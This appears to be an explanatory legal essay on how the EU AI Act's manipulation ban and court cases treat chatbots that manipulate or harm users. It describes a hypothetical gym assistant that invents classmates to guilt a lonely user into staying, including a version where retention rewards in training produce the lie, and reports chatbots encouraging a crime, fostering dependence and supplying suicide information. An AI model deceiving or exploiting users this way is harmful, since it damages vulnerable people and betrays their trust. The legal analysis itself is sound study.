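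An amendment from July 2026 gives the Commission's reading some support. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that legislators added bans on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. These bans prohibit use only where the deployer acts "for the purpose of" generating or manipulating such material, and legislators attached no similar condition to the manipulation ban. This is only modest evidence, since they weren't reconsidering that ban, but it shows that they know how to make a deployer's purpose decisive.

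### Defining "purposefully manipulative"

The final text of the Act doesn't define purposefully manipulative techniques. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a draft for leaving this and other key terms unclear. They proposed identifying such techniques by three features taken from Carroll and colleagues: an incentive to change people, intent, and covertness. For intent, they adopted the version of Ashton's test that requires the outcome to benefit the system.

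Under this definition, a regulator would have to show something like functional intent. That would fit the middle position, that a system manipulates only if it aims at the influence. But it would exclude an assistant that lies to lonely people only because it copies the sales letters in its training data. The Commission's wider reading would include that assistant, and it seems better for a law meant to prevent harm, because the copied lie can do just as much damage. The narrower definition is better for deciding whether the system itself was a manipulator.

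Covertness is a more troublesome criterion, because some manipulation, such as a guilt trip, can be done openly. Franklin and colleagues treat covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes fails, but a regulator who required it would miss some of the clearest cases of manipulation.

Their definition of deception fits Dana's case badly. It concerns false impressions that a system intentionally creates about its own "goals, capabilities, operations, or effects", but the assistant lied about her classmates. It also includes likely significant harm, which the Act already requires separately. The Commission's simpler definition covers false or misleading information about anything, so it includes the lie.

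They also wanted the ban to cover changes to people's preferences as well as their behaviour, since a system might change what someone wants long before she acts on it. For example, a companion chatbot might gradually make a user prefer it to her friends. The final text still refers only to behaviour.

*Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) offers definitions and also uses psychology and behavioural economics to identify three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that an AI system might use. Inspectors could check a system's messages against such a list without knowing why the system wrote them, but the check would miss any new technique the system invented.

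### The ban in force

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026). Member states told the Commission that they had little practical experience with the bans, and most of those consulted saw no need yet to change the list of banned practices. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

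The July 2026 amendments left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, but changed who enforces it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive authority over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company provides both. If the software company built the gym's assistant on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise it; with another company's model, a national authority normally would.

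The European Commission thinks companion and self-help chatbots may fall under the ban if they manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in a harmful way, and it plans to monitor them closely.

### Dana's message under the Act

The ban probably doesn't apply in any of the three versions, because keeping a gym membership for a few more months is unlikely to be significant harm. Dana would do better to rely on consumer law. The European Commission notes that the EU's rules against misleading and aggressive commercial practices don't require significant harm, and that a practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Her complaint would naturally be against the gym, whether the manager or the assistant had thought of the lie.

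If Dana were deep in debt and the message persuaded her to sign a ten-year contract that made her lose her home, the harm would be significant. The outcome under the Act would then depend on the other conditions.

| Version | What the assistant did | Who might have broken the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: the manager wrote the message | Corrected and sent an appeal to guilt | Perhaps the gym, though it is doubtful that the assistant "deployed" the technique |
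| B: "keep her, whatever works" | Chose the weakness, the hour and the lie | The gym, and the software company if it failed to guard against foreseeable manipulation |
| C: polite reminders requested, retention rewarded | Did the same because of its training | The software company, and the gym if it had reason to expect such messages |
| C with a careful developer | Did the same despite tests and precautions | Probably neither, if neither could have foreseen the harm |

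Version A is the clearest case of manipulation by a person, but it fits the ban least well, because the ban fits best where the system contributes most. The manager chose the technique and used the assistant much as he might have used a typewriter. If he had sent the same message by post, the AI Act wouldn't apply.

Dana's loneliness raises a smaller difficulty. A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission excludes loneliness from this ban because anyone can be lonely, but accepts that exploiting loneliness may fall under the first ban. It also treats exploitative timing as manipulation, for example when a system secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. If the assistant used Dana's old chats without a proper legal basis, data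 protection law might also apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* states that data protection law already strictly regulates manipulative practices that rely on personal data.

The Act can also bind a chatbot's provider when it doesn't cover the person who uses the chatbot to manipulate someone. Suppose one of the two brothers who wanted their aunt to change her will had used a chatbot at home to write the frightening story. The duties of deployers don't apply to purely personal use unless it is criminal, so the Act might not cover him. The provider would still have to take reasonable precautions against such foreseeable misuse.

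### The airline's chatbot

Courts and tribunals have also heard cases in which companies denied responsibility for what their chatbots wrote. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to travel after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel, as another page of its website made clear. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt brought a claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

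In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the suggestion remarkable. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay about C$650 in damages.

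Describing the chatbot as part of a website sounds like the instrument view, but the airline would probably have lost even if the tribunal had compared the chatbot to an employee, since employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. The tribunal also didn't need to consider manipulation. The chatbot had given a wrong answer, and the tribunal could decide the case without knowing whether its training had favored answers that sell tickets.

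### A chatbot that encourages a crime

The defendant in *R v Chail* (2023) was the man who had broken into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. *Manipulation and the AI Act* reports that his Replika companion had approved of his plan to kill the Queen and reassured him that he would succeed and that they would be together forever. Chail pleaded guilty to offences including one under the Treason Act 1842 and received a nine-year sentence, to begin in a secure hospital.

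The court therefore treated Chail as the actor and the chatbot's encouragement as part of the background to his sentence. Neither the chatbot nor its maker was on trial, so the judge had no reason to decide whether the chatbot had manipulated Chail. Manipulation alone wouldn't have made him an innocent agent, because he knew what he was planning to do. The case doesn't settle whether a system can manipulate someone into a crime, and encouraging a plan someone already has may not be manipulation.

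In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (2026), Laura Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, describes a case in which Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation and was considering charges against OpenAI or its developers. Before a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, the gunman had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting there and when the student union was busiest.

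Sheppard thinks a human who gave the chatbot's answers would have been an accomplice. But an accomplice generally has to share the criminal's purpose, and she expects OpenAI's staff to argue that they didn't. In a 1967 California case, a man who ran a telephone answering service knew that some of his customers were prostitutes but treated them like his other customers, and the court held that his knowledge didn't make him guilty. She suggests that prosecutors might instead base a case on a "functional equivalent" of mens rea in the chatbot itself, but leaves open who would then be punished.

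Her functional equivalent is knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime, combined with giving answers that clearly help someone commit it. This is weaker than functional intent, because a system could have that knowledge and give those answers without aiming to further the crime. It also describes assistance rather than manipulation, since a system that answers a question about opening hours doesn't manipulate the person who asks.

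A company is more likely to be guilty of a crime when it builds its service around the wrongdoing. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* contrasts two American prosecutions. Managers of the website Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to help customers avoid detection, and courts convicted several of them. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case during the trial. A company that knows its chatbot occasionally manipulates people is more like FedEx, while one that designs features to exploit lonely users is more like Backpage.

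### Suits over harm to users

In the American civil cases, users' families have sued the companies directly. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed characters that drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence. She also sued Google for its part in developing the technology.

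In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle this case and several others brought by families, which left liability undecided.

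The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to depend on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. Their legal claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product. Seven more suits against the company, over suicides and delusions, followed that month.

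In both sets of cases, the claimants treat the company as the legal actor and the chatbot as its product. This helps them because a defective design claim doesn't require proof that anyone at the company wanted a child to become dependent on a chatbot, only that the design was defective and caused the harm. A negligence claim also depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

### Whether these outcomes support the instrument view

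Nobody in these cases has held a chatbot liable, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected the idea that a chatbot could be responsible for its own actions. Someone who thinks an AI system is always an instrument could take this as confirmation.

But the outcomes would have been the same even if the instrument view were false. A chatbot has no legal personality and no money, so a claimant who wants compensation has to sue a person or a company. The choice of defendant is therefore no evidence about whose act the manipulation was.

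A person can also be liable for harm that another creature did. In *People v. Knoller*, which Just Security describes, a California woman kept two large dogs despite repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. They killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building, and a jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter. The murder conviction led to a long dispute on appeal over how much risk she had to be aware of. The dogs were the attackers, and Knoller was at fault for exposing the neighbour to them. She hadn't set them on the neighbour, so they weren't her weapon or her innocent agents in a planned killing.

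The software company in version C could be in a similar position. If it had known about the invented classmates and released the assistant anyway, it would be liable for what it exposed Dana to, even if the lie was the assistant's own act. A claim for defective design can depend on that exposure. The stronger the evidence that a chatbot picks out lonely users and exploits their loneliness, the easier it is to argue that the product is defective.

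A company might argue that its system's own choice broke the chain of causation. That argument should fail, because in the usual version of the rule only a person's act can break the chain. A court can therefore accept that the system chose to lie and still hold the company liable for the result. Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, Operational Agency, the choice could even be evidence against the company.

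So a court can usually decide Dana's case without saying who manipulated her, but it can't ignore how the assistant came to lie. Her lawyers would want to know whether the reward for retention produced the lie, because that would help show that the software company should have foreseen it. If the lie was a fluke, the company would have a better defence, and there would be less reason to call the assistant the manipulator.
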